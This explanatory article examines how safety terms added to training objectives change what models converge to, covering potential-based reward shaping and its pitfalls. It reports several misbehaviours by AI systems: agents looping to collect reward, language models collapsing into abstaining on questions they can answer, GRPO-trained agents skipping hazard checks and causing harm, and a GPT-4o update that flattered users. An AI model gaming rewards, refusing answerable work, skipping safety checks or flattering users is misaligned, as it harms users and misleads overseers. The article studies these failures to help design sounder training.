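# When Safety Terms Added to a Training Objective Change What the Model Converges To

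## What it means for an added term to leave the solution unchanged

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a single score. Developers often build that score by combining a base objective, such as a reward for correct or helpful answers, with an added safety term, such as a penalty for harmful ones. The best solution to the combined score is sometimes, but not always, the best solution to the base objective. Training also sometimes settles on a model that is best for neither.

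A developer who wants a model to stop giving confident wrong answers could penalize each wrong answer and let the model reply "I don't know" for a payoff of zero. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this on grade-school maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model. When the model answered, it was right about 70 percent of the time. At that accuracy, a penalty of 2.34 per wrong answer makes answering and abstaining worth the same on average. With a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on 1 to 3 percent of problems it had not trained on, about as often as before training. With four times that penalty, it abstained on 99 percent or more in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

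Nobody asked for that result. Even at the larger penalty, a right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, so answering is still the better choice wherever the model is right more than about 90 percent of the time. The model therefore maximizes its reward by answering the easy problems and abstaining on the rest. What the developer needed to stay the same, and what would have guaranteed it, depends on what counts as "the solution". The phrase "does not change the solution" is used in at least five senses.

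### The vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a model learns from numerical rewards. A state is the situation the model faces; for a language model, that is the prompt plus any text generated so far. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action or response in each state. The model receives a reward after each step. The discounted return is the sum of all the rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by two steps counts as 0.81. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Several policies can tie, so the optimal set contains every optimal policy.

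Other kinds of training minimize a number called a loss, and flipping the sign of a reward turns it into a loss. In both cases, training usually follows the gradient, which lists how fast the objective changes as each parameter changes slightly. Training takes a small step in the direction that improves the objective, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The steps stop at a stationary point, where every entry of the gradient is zero. The optimum is often a stationary point, but bad solutions can be stationary too.

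### One prompt, three responses

A very small example is enough to keep these ideas apart. One prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Careful answer | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0 |

A policy here is a set of three probabilities that sum to one. There is only one step, so discounting has no effect and the return is the reward. If the base objective is average helpfulness, the only optimal policy gives the full answer every time and causes an average harm of 0.8.

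Gradient training reaches that policy from most starting points, though at different speeds. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per response and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. The slope for each score is the probability of that response times the gap between its reward and the current average reward. When all three responses are equally likely, the average is 0.6 and the slope for the full answer is about 0.13. When the model refuses 98 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly, that slope falls to about 0.009, roughly fifteen times smaller, even though the full answer's reward is now much further above the average. If the model always refuses, every slope is zero, so that policy is stationary despite being the least helpful one available.

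### Five senses of "unchanged"

The table runs from the strongest sense to the weakest. Each case uses the three responses above, with helpfulness as the base objective.

| Sense | What stays the same | A case where it holds and the sense above it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | The order of all policies, from worst to best | Add 0.5 to every response. The rewards change and the order does not. |
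| Same optimal set | Exactly the same policies are best | Pay a bonus of 0.65 for refusing. The full answer still wins, but refusal (0.75) overtakes the careful answer (0.7). |
| Surviving optimum | At least one old optimum is still optimal | Pay a bonus of 0.3 for the careful answer. It now ties with the full answer at 1.0. |
| Same constrained optimum | The combined objective picks the most helpful policy within a stated harm limit | Limit average harm to 0.1 and subtract the harm from the reward. The careful answer wins with 0.6, and the full answer drops to 0.2. |
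| Same trained model | Training ends in the same place with the term as without it | Start from a model that always refuses and subtract seven times the harm. Refusal becomes the optimum, ahead of the careful answer that the 0.1 limit calls for, but training stays at refusal either way. |

A penalty can preserve the ranking of responses but change the ranking of policies, because a policy can mix responses. Subtracting a quarter of the harm from helpfulness keeps the three responses in order, with scores of 0.8 for the full answer, 0.675 for the careful answer and 0.1 for the refusal. Suppose one policy always gives the careful answer, while another gives the full answer three times in four and refuses otherwise. The mixed policy scores higher on helpfulness alone, by 0.775 to 0.7, but lower with the penalty, by 0.625 to 0.675. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, but a training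 run that stops short of it could stop at a different policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies, because practical algorithms often come with no guarantee of finding an optimal one. Their main result on optimal policies describes exactly which changes of reward keep the optimal set the same in a given environment.

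A claim that an added term leaves the optimal set unchanged should also state which rewards and environments it covers. The 0.65 bonus for refusing leaves the set unchanged only because of the other numbers in the table; if the full answer were worth 0.7, refusing would score highest. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) calls an added reward optimality-preserving only if it leaves the optimal set unchanged for every base reward and in every environment that allows only a given set of moves between states. Potential-based shaping, which adds a reward built from differences between numbers attached to states, meets that standard when those numbers are bounded and γ is below 1.

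Knowing only that the old optimum is still optimal is much less reassuring, because it may be tied with a new one, and the training run then determines which the model converges to. The 0.3 bonus ties the full answer with a safer one, which few developers would mind. But a 0.9 bonus for refusing ties the full answer with refusal, even though the old optimum survives in exactly the same sense.

The first three senses run from strongest to weakest, since the same ranking implies the same optimal set, which implies a surviving optimum. The constrained sense falls outside this order because the developer now wants the most helpful policy whose harm stays within the limit, rather than the most helpful policy overall. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, call a solution feasible if it meets the requirements, and they count an infeasible one as inadmissible however well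 it performs. By that standard, a term that preserves the full answer has failed, because the full answer breaks the limit. The theory of Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the optimum would improve if the limit were relaxed slightly, addresses whether a penalty with a fixed weight can find the constrained optimum at all.

### What training adds

The last of the five senses is the weakest claim about the objective, but it is the one users encounter, and none of the other four guarantees it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that preserving the intended optimum does not establish that optimisation will be stable or robust.

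Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out how such a failure happens. They studied the same scoring rule as in the maths experiment: 1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The optimal policy under this rule answers whenever the chance of being right is high enough to justify the risk, and abstains otherwise. But their training mixture had so many hard questions that answering everything lost points on average. The hard questions push the model toward abstaining, and because all questions share the same parameters, the model also abstains more on easy ones. As abstention nears certainty, the gradient fades, as it does near certain refusal in the three-response example, so further training does little to restore the answers to easy questions.

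In Che and colleagues' runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the collapse into not answering took ten training steps. On 500 held-out questions from the easy group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly. When Che and colleagues switched off the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The average reward climbs toward zero during such a collapse because a model that never answers never loses points, so a developer watching the reward curve would see steady improvement. A larger model, in a single run, collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

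This account depends on parameters being shared across questions. Che and colleagues prove that a policy with a separate adjustable number for every question does not collapse in this way under plain gradient training. They also chose a deliberately unfavourable mixture. Still, something similar plausibly happened in the maths experiment, where Bottman and Oblomkov note that abstention on a problem depended on more than the model's success rate on that problem.

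The change can also be abrupt. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports training runs that differed only in the reward for abstaining, with the reward fixed at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. When the reward for abstaining was also −1, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 they answered far fewer questions, and raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference. The optimal policy would have changed gradually, because the chance of being right below which it abstains rises from 5 percent at a reward of −0.9 to 50 percent at a reward of 0.

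Any comparison of trained models must also allow for chance. Bottman and Oblomkov also used a logic task in which the model could either bluff for a sure payoff or attempt an honest answer that a program checks. Two runs with identical rewards, differing only in the order of the training data, were 76 and 35 percent honest after 100 steps. Comparing one run with an added term to one run without it would therefore give only weak evidence of whether the term changes the solution.

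### When the optimum ought to move

In the three-response example, leaving the solution unchanged would be a defect, because the base objective favours the response with a harm of 0.8 and a safety term that preserves the optimal set preserves that harm. Subtracting the harm once moves the optimum to the careful answer, which is presumably why a developer would add the term. Subtracting it seven times moves the optimum to refusal, which the developer may not have wanted. The two terms have the same form, and whether each result is a success or a mistake depends only on the developer's purpose.

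In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a base reward whose solution a safety term would need to change. They trained language-model agents on harmless requests in which a hidden hazard made the direct route destructive in roughly one episode in ten. Checking first lowered the reward slightly every time, so episodes that skipped the check earned more on average. Training used GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and it removed the checks. On one benchmark, the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm rose from 31 to 86 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 34 to 86 percent for OLMo-3-7B.

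Making the penalty four or eight times larger barely helped. The safety term left behaviour nearly unchanged, which here was a failure, because most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation and the agents rarely checked before acting. Dong and colleagues trace this to GRPO, which divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. When the penalty for a disaster dominates the spread, its exact size cancels out, and training still rewards the shortcut in the many groups without a disaster. Their alternative gives more weight to the worst attempts in each group. It cut Qwen3-8B's harm rate on that benchmark to zero and OLMo-3-7B's to 28 percent. On their own benchmark, Qwen3-8B still caused harm in 66.5 percent of hazardous episodes, down from 91.6 percent before training.

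A change to the solution is therefore a fault if the developer did not intend it or did not notice it. Intention is easier to judge when the developer has written it down. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties where a quantity is a soft preference to trade against others, but object to fixed penalties where it is a requirement. A developer who has stated a harm limit of 0.1 can more easily tell whether a drift to refusal is an error than one who has only chosen a penalty weight.

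Noticing a change is harder, as two cases at OpenAI show. Both began with a reward signal that had side effects, though neither involved a safety term. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76 percent of the datasets that the company audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses outside that personality, where the reward never applied. Staff and users noticed it by reading the answers, as no evaluation score fell and no training metric spiked to reveal it.

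The earlier case, which did more damage, began in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

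## Reward terms that cannot change the optimal policy

Reinforcement learning researchers had seen extra rewards cause unwanted effects long before OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) addressed the problem with a family of extra rewards that leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. These potential-based shaping rewards give the agent reward for entering a promising state and subtract reward for leaving it.

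### The bicycle that went in circles

In the best-known failure, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because on each lap it collected reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

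*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of university slides on Ng and colleagues' paper, reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Every move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move, which should speed up learning, makes a step forward and a step back net +1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than the reward for reaching the goal.

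*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the failure on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent received a reward for every move right or down, since the goal lay in the bottom right corner. It got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had found a loop that earned reward. Process rewards, which a language model receives for intermediate steps of a solution, carry the same risk if the model can repeat the steps.

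### The theorem and its proof

The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

To see why, follow the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

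[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which policy is optimal.

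Shaping also leaves the best action in each state unchanged, because it lowers Q*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action a. Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Klassen derives this from the Bellman equation, which sets Q*(s, a) equal to the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the best Q* value in the state that follows. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q* − Φ as its solution. The values of any other policy shift by the same amount, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum still falls 0.05 short after shaping.

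The result has a forerunner. *Reward Shaping*, an online chapter on the subject, credits Porteus with an earlier version in 1975.

### A safety check that pays too well

Suppose an agent is working on a task with discount factor γ = 0.9. It can finish, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or it can enter a safety check. From the check it can only return to the task, where it has the same two options.

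| Move | Base reward | With a plain bonus of 0.3 | With Φ(check) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work → done | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work → check | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Check → work | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

Under the base reward, finishing immediately is worth 1. Checking once and then finishing is worth 0.81, because the reward arrives two steps later. Looping forever is worth 0.

With the plain bonus, the optimal policy is to check forever and never finish the task. A looping agent collects 0.3 immediately and another 0.3 every two steps, for a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58.

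With Φ(check) = 0.3 and a potential of zero elsewhere, the agent receives a reward of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 when it enters the check. It receives a reward of −0.3 when it leaves one step later, which is discounted to −0.27, so each lap adds up to zero. Looping is therefore worth 0, one check followed by finishing is worth 0.81, and finishing at once is worth 1, exactly as under the base reward.

### Terms too small to change the answer

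A plain bonus does no damage if it is small enough. If the bonus is b, looping forever is worth b/0.19, which stays below 1 as long as b is below 0.19. That threshold equals the value lost to a single detour, since one check lowers the value of finishing from 1 to 0.81, and a smaller bonus does not make up for the loss. At exactly 0.19, every policy has the same value, whether it finishes at once, after ten checks or never.

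Among deterministic policies, which pick one action in each state, let Δ be the difference in base return between an optimal policy and the best suboptimal one. Policies that randomise are excluded because their returns can be arbitrarily close to the optimum, which would make Δ zero. Suppose the added term contributes at least m and at most M to the return of any policy. A suboptimal policy can then gain at most M − m relative to an optimal one. If M − m is less than Δ, every suboptimal policy still has a lower total return than every optimal one.

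For a bonus between 0 and b per step, the discounted total lies between 0 and b/(1 − γ), so any b below (1 − γ)Δ is safe. In the loop example, Δ is 1 and this limit is 0.1. The true threshold is higher, at 0.19, because the limit is calculated for a bonus at every step and the agent can collect one only every second step. If several policies originally tied for best, a small term may still break the tie, but it cannot make a worse policy optimal.

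A developer who relies on the safety term being small has to know Δ, and finding Δ usually requires solving the problem first. The threshold also depends on details unrelated to safety. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold drops from 0.19 to about 0.02, and a bonus of 0.1 that was harmless now keeps the agent in the loop. The main advantage of potential-based shaping is that the developer doesn't need to know Δ or the threshold.

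### The converse, stated exactly

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any term that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some base reward in which adding it changes the optimal policies. Such a term can still be harmless in a particular case. The bonus of 0.1 in the loop example is not potential-based, but it does not change the optimal policy when γ is 0.9. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions can only guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same by using a potential-based term.

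Roughly, a term that is not potential-based can change the optimal policy because some state is the start of two endless routes along which the term adds up to different totals, say 0.5 and 0.2. If the agent can choose between these routes and the base reward favours the 0.2 route by 0.1, adding the term makes the 0.5 route the better choice.

Ng and colleagues' proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, but designers usually know more than that. For example, they may know that a robot on a grid cannot jump from one corner to the other. Jenner and colleagues proved the converse under much weaker assumptions. Their proof requires only that, wherever a state has two possible successors, some environment consistent with the designer's knowledge lets the agent choose between them. Knowing that the world is a grid with walls in unknown places therefore doesn't make any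 additional terms safe.

When the environment is fully known, many terms besides potential-based ones are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the general condition in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*: every action that was optimal must remain tied for best, and every other action must remain strictly worse. They prove that any non-trivial environment has terms that meet this condition and are not potential-based. Their method takes an arbitrary bonus and adjusts it only where it would reverse a preference between actions. The ideal form of the method needs the true optimal values, but knowing those already amounts to solving the problem. In practice, the method uses the learner's current estimates, so the protection depends on how accurate they are.

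### Which changes of reward preserve what

Which reward changes are harmless depends on what has to stay the same, so Skalse and colleagues proved several results for a fixed, known environment, including the one on optimal policies. One change they consider is redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the average.

| What has to stay the same | Reward changes that keep it the same |
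|---|---|
| The values Q*(s, a) | Redistribution |
| Softmax policies, which favour better actions without excluding worse ones | Redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions best in every state |
| The return of every complete run from the start | Potential-based shaping with zero potential at all starting states, and changes to moves the agent can never reach |
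| Noisy human comparisons of complete runs | Potential-based shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and changes to moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy human comparisons of fragments of runs | Changes to impossible moves only |

The row on softmax policies shows how potential-based shaping differs from a bonus that is merely small. In the loop example, the value of checking is 0.19 lower than the value of finishing. A policy that weights each action by the exponential of ten times its value therefore checks 13 percent of the time. A plain bonus of 0.1 narrows the gap to 0.09 and raises that share to 29 percent, although finishing is still the optimal action. With potential-based shaping, the share stays at 13 percent because both values drop by the same amount. Many training methods deliberately reward some randomness, and in those methods a term that preserves the optimum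 may still change the target policy.

Human comparisons of fragments are the most sensitive to shaping because fragments can end in different states. When a run stops early, the shaping terms in the proof don't fully cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T), so two fragments with the same base reward can have different total rewards after shaping.

Skalse and colleagues also warn that a reward change that is harmless in one environment can change the optimal policy in another. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes in training, and we add 1 to the reward for the first and subtract 1 from the reward for the second. The action's average reward stays the same. But if the first outcome occurs 90 percent of the time in deployment, the same change raises the average by 0.8, which could easily make the action the best one. They prove that wherever the two environments differ, redistributing reward in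 this way can produce any average rewards in the second environment. Potential-based shaping still preserves the optimal policy in the new environment, because the proof that it does so never uses the transition probabilities.

### Conditions that are easy to break

The proof is short, and each step depends on a condition that ordinary code can violate.

When an episode ends, the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) stops shrinking, so every terminal state must have a potential of zero. Giving them all the same non-zero potential is not enough, because the leftover would still depend on when the episode ended. Adding a constant to every reward can break this condition. Adding 0.5 to every response made no difference in the one-prompt example, where every policy took one step, but in the loop example it makes finishing worth 1.5 and looping worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Adding 0.5 per step is equivalent to using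 a potential of −5 in every state, including the terminal state, whose potential should be zero. As Bahrpeyma points out, a potential computed by a neural network will generally not be zero at terminal states unless the code sets it to zero.

The shaping term must also use the agent's discount factor. Suppose a programmer leaves γ out and writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent still discounts at 0.9. With Φ(check) = 3, entering the check gives a reward of 3, and leaving it one step later gives −3, which is discounted to −2.7. Each lap therefore adds 0.3, and looping forever is again worth 1.58, as with the plain bonus.

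A potential that grows without bound over time can change the optimal policy. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the potential starts at 2, grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at every step, and drops to zero when the episode ends. Every ordinary step then adds 0.9 × (2/0.9) − 2 = 0. Finishing immediately gives a total of 1 − 2 = −1, whereas an agent that loops forever never has the 2 subtracted. An unbounded potential causes no such problem if it grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it, as a simple count of steps does.

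Developers often want the potential to change during training as they learn more about which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that it can change without altering the optimal policy, provided that the potential used when the agent arrives in a state is also used when it leaves. The extra reward becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), and its discounted sum is still minus the initial potential of the starting state. Suppose the code broke this condition by using the latest potential when the agent leaves. If the potential of the check fell from 0.3 to 0.1 while the agent was inside, the agent would have received 0.27 for entering but would lose only 0.09 for leaving, a net gain of 0.18.

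Replay, in which a system stores past steps and trains on them again, makes that mistake easy. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. Recomputing only the arrival part with a newer potential destroys the cancellation. Recomputing both parts with the current potential is sound at that moment, but it changes the learner's problem slightly with every update, and how well training copes with that is an open question. Bahrpeyma also cautions that if the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to an enlarged problem whose states include the learner, and does not automatically carry over to the original environment.

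### Advice about actions

Many of the rules a safety team wants to express are about actions rather than states, such as checking before finishing or asking before deleting. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, with an extra reward of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The discounted sum of these rewards still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state. The agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back whenever it compares actions.

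Without that correction, an agent can choose a suboptimal action. In the loop example, if finishing has a potential of 1.5 and every other action has a potential of 0, the learned value of finishing drops from 1 to −0.5. An agent that is looping then keeps looping, because the learned value of carrying on is 0. Adding the potentials back restores the value of finishing to 1, so the agent finishes.

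Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to spare experts from designing potentials. In their method, the expert can supply any reward for actions. A second value function learns from the negative of that reward while the agent trains, and its latest estimates serve as potentials that depend on both time and action. Once those estimates settle, the extra reward equals the expert's reward on average. They argued that the agent only had to correct for the potential's initial value, so it needed no correction if the potential started at zero.

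In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a mistake in that argument. The potential's initial value is the right correction only for the first state and action the agent visits. After that, the right correction is the potential's current value, which has usually moved away from zero.

They tested this on a two-by-two grid where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and a bad expert rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Agents trained with the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but agents that added the current potential back did. The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice, so they were unlikely to expose the flaw.

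The original claim was too strong. If the extra reward equals the expert's reward on average, the agent is in effect maximising the sum of the two rewards. The converse theorem rules out any guarantee that the optimal policy will stay the same for every expert and every environment.

With advice from a good expert on the same small grid, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one with no advice. Positive advice makes the potential increasingly negative, so adding its latest value back penalises the actions the expert recommends.

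Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged and using the advice only to bias the agent's choice of action, with the weight of that bias falling to zero during training. This method reached the optimal policy with the bad expert and sped up learning with good ones. The guarantee comes from switching the advice off, so it is useful only if the agent can still change its policy afterwards. A policy that has come to abstain almost always, like those in Che and colleagues' runs, might recover very slowly.

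Another way to add an arbitrary bonus without changing the optimal policy is to give it during the episode and subtract the total at the end, adjusted for discounting. Forbes and colleagues describe two earlier methods built on this idea. It requires episodes that end, since an agent in an endless loop would never reach the step where the total is subtracted. The bonus for a step also must not depend on what the agent does later.

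### What the guarantee means for a safety term

A potential-based term cannot make a safe policy optimal if it was not already optimal. In the loop example, the base reward gives the agent no reason to check. Raising Φ(check) to 100 adds 90 to the reward for entering that state and subtracts 100 for leaving it, but the optimal policy still finishes without checking. In the one-prompt example, each response ends the episode, so the term adds −Φ(prompt) to the reward for all three responses. The full answer, with a harm of 0.8, therefore remains optimal whatever potential the developer picks.

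Such a term can help the learner find a policy that was already optimal. Suppose that finishing without a check fails one time in ten, with a penalty of 5, that a check prevents this, and that the state records whether the check has happened. Finishing unchecked is now worth 0.5 on average, and checking first is worth 0.81. The safe policy is optimal, but a learner may take a while to discover it, because nine in ten unchecked attempts earn the full reward of 1. A potential on the check gives the learner 0.27 as soon as it checks. Without that potential, the learner would see the benefit of checking only when an unchecked attempt occasionally failed.

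Klassen notes that the most helpful potential would be the optimal value of each state. In the original loop example, those values are 1 for work, 0.9 for the check and 0 for done. With these potentials, the agent gets a reward of 0 for finishing, 0 for going back to work and −0.19 for entering the check, so it can learn from a single step that the detour is a mistake. A developer who already had those values would not need to train the agent, so real potentials are rough guesses at them.

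Bahrpeyma reports Wiewiora's 2003 result that, for Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. This holds as long as the agent chooses actions by comparing their values within each state. Different starting values change how fast such a learner reaches an optimal policy, and perhaps which of several tied policies it reaches, but not which policies are optimal.

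If the safe policy was not optimal under the base reward, but a correctly implemented potential-based term still makes the trained agent safer, then the agent has not reached the optimum. Longer training or a better optimiser could remove the improvement. The agents that Dong and colleagues trained were in this position, because skipping the check earned more reward on average, and no choice of potentials would have changed that. A developer who wants the check to be optimal has to penalise skipping it, either in the base reward or through a term that can change the optimal policy, such as a hinge penalty, which subtracts reward for harm above a stated limit.

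## Shaping terms in training, from control agents to language models

The shaping theorem describes where training would end if it reached an optimum. Most runs stop earlier, when the budget runs out or the score stops rising, and by then two rewards with the same optimal policies can have produced very different agents. For the simplest learners, Wiewiora (2003) showed that shaping with a potential has the same effect throughout training as adding that potential to the learner's starting values.

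### A potential as a first guess

A tabular Q-learning agent stores one estimate for each action in each state. After each move, it computes a target, the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state, and shifts the stored estimate part of the way towards that target. Because of this update, shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting every estimate for state s at Φ(s).

In the loop example, Φ(check) is 0.3 and γ is 0.9. Suppose a shaped agent starts with a table of zeros, and an unshaped agent starts with a table that lists the check at 0.3. When the shaped agent enters the check, it receives 0.27 and its estimate of later reward is 0, so its target is 0.27. The unshaped agent receives nothing for the same move, but its target is also 0.27, because 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. On leaving, the shaped agent receives −0.3 against an estimate of 0, and the unshaped agent receives 0 against an estimate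 of 0.3, so both fall short by 0.3. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the agents make the same choices.

A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which the agent gradually revises from experience. The agent needs less exploration if the guess is good, but takes time to unlearn a bad one. The equivalence is exact only when the agent stores its values in a table and the potential stays fixed during training.

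### Why the offset matters

If a potential acts as an initial value estimate, its effect should depend on the estimates the agent already has. Müller and Kudenko (2025) describe this dependence in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Early in training, every estimate still has the same starting value q, and the estimate for an action rises only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q. With γ = 0.95, that threshold is 0 when q is 0 and 0.05 when q is 1. A good move with a shaped reward of 0.02 therefore raises the estimate when q is 0 but lowers it when q is 1, so the agent that started at 1 tries a different action next time.

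They tested this on a 25-by-25 grid with the best possible potential, the optimal value of each state. An agent whose estimates started at zero converged quickly, but agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. An agent with estimates starting at 1 has to try every action before it can identify the good ones. An agent with estimates starting at −1 tends to repeat whatever it tried first, because almost any result is better than −1.

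Making the potential larger doesn't fix the mismatch. In a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere, the reward for the last move becomes 1 minus the potential of the state before the goal. If that potential is above 1, an agent whose estimates start at zero at first learns a negative value for reaching the goal. Adding a constant offset to the potential of every non-terminal state works better, because it changes the reward for every move between those states by the same amount, which the designer can choose to cancel the mismatch. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko combined three starting values for the agent's estimates with several offsets. For each starting value, only the matching offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

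The offset has a side effect at the end of an episode, where the potential has to be zero. Suppose every move gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.95 and the estimates start at 0. Cancelling the −1 means lowering the potential of every non-terminal state by 20, so the agent gets a bonus of 20 whenever an episode ends, even if it ran out of time. With this reward and the right offset, runs either converged very quickly or got stuck returning to places where an earlier episode had timed out.

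That problem did not appear with neural networks, but the offset still mattered. In Cart Pole, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, shaping sped up learning when the offset lowered the reward per step or left it unchanged. Offsets that raised the reward per step kept performance close to zero, even though all of these rewards are equivalent under the theorem.

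### When a safe correction stops the learning

Many bonuses are not potentials, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to convert them. Forbes and colleagues tested several conversions on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. The standard exploration reward is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. This bonus can distort behaviour. Agents trained with it tend to seek out danger, a habit researchers have nicknamed "dancing with skulls".

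Subtracting the whole bonus in the last step of the episode failed because later rewards are discounted, so cancelling a bonus from the start takes a much larger penalty at the end. The discount factor for the bonus was 0.99 and episodes could last 4,500 steps, so the penalty could be more than 10¹⁹ times the original bonus. Penalties of that size kept the agent standing still, and it never scored a point.

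Taking each bonus back one step later avoids the explosion, and this delay did best of those Forbes and colleagues tried. Over ten runs per version, it still scored significantly below the uncorrected bonus. They also tried the method Behboudian and colleagues had proposed for expert advice, which fades the bonus to zero, and set it to reach zero by the halfway point of training. Scores began well but dropped rapidly as the bonus neared zero and the reward approached the correct one, and they never recovered.

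Their explanation is that potential-based methods remove too much, because they make the expected future total of the bonus the same whatever the agent does next. Suppose the bonus were a copy of the game score. Adding it would double every reward and leave the optimal policies unchanged, but a potential-based conversion would still cancel the useful information in it. The action-dependent method adjusts a bonus only where it would reverse a preference between actions, so it would leave this one unchanged.

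All three versions of the action-dependent method beat the fading bonus over 20 runs each. The best one gave the agent the plain bonus at first and phased in the correction as the value estimates improved. Forbes and colleagues report a significant lead over the plain bonus only for this version (p = 0.038), which is fairly weak evidence given that they tested three. The proof requires accurate value estimates and a learner that never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it.

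### A term designed to move the optimum

Some terms are added to correct a base reward that has the wrong optimum. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars it could not sense. The pillars' layout was the same in every episode, apart from a drift of up to 15 millimetres, so the policy could learn roughly where they stood, but it could learn their size only from the reward. The reward subtracted 0.05 for every step and 0.2 for each step inside a pillar.

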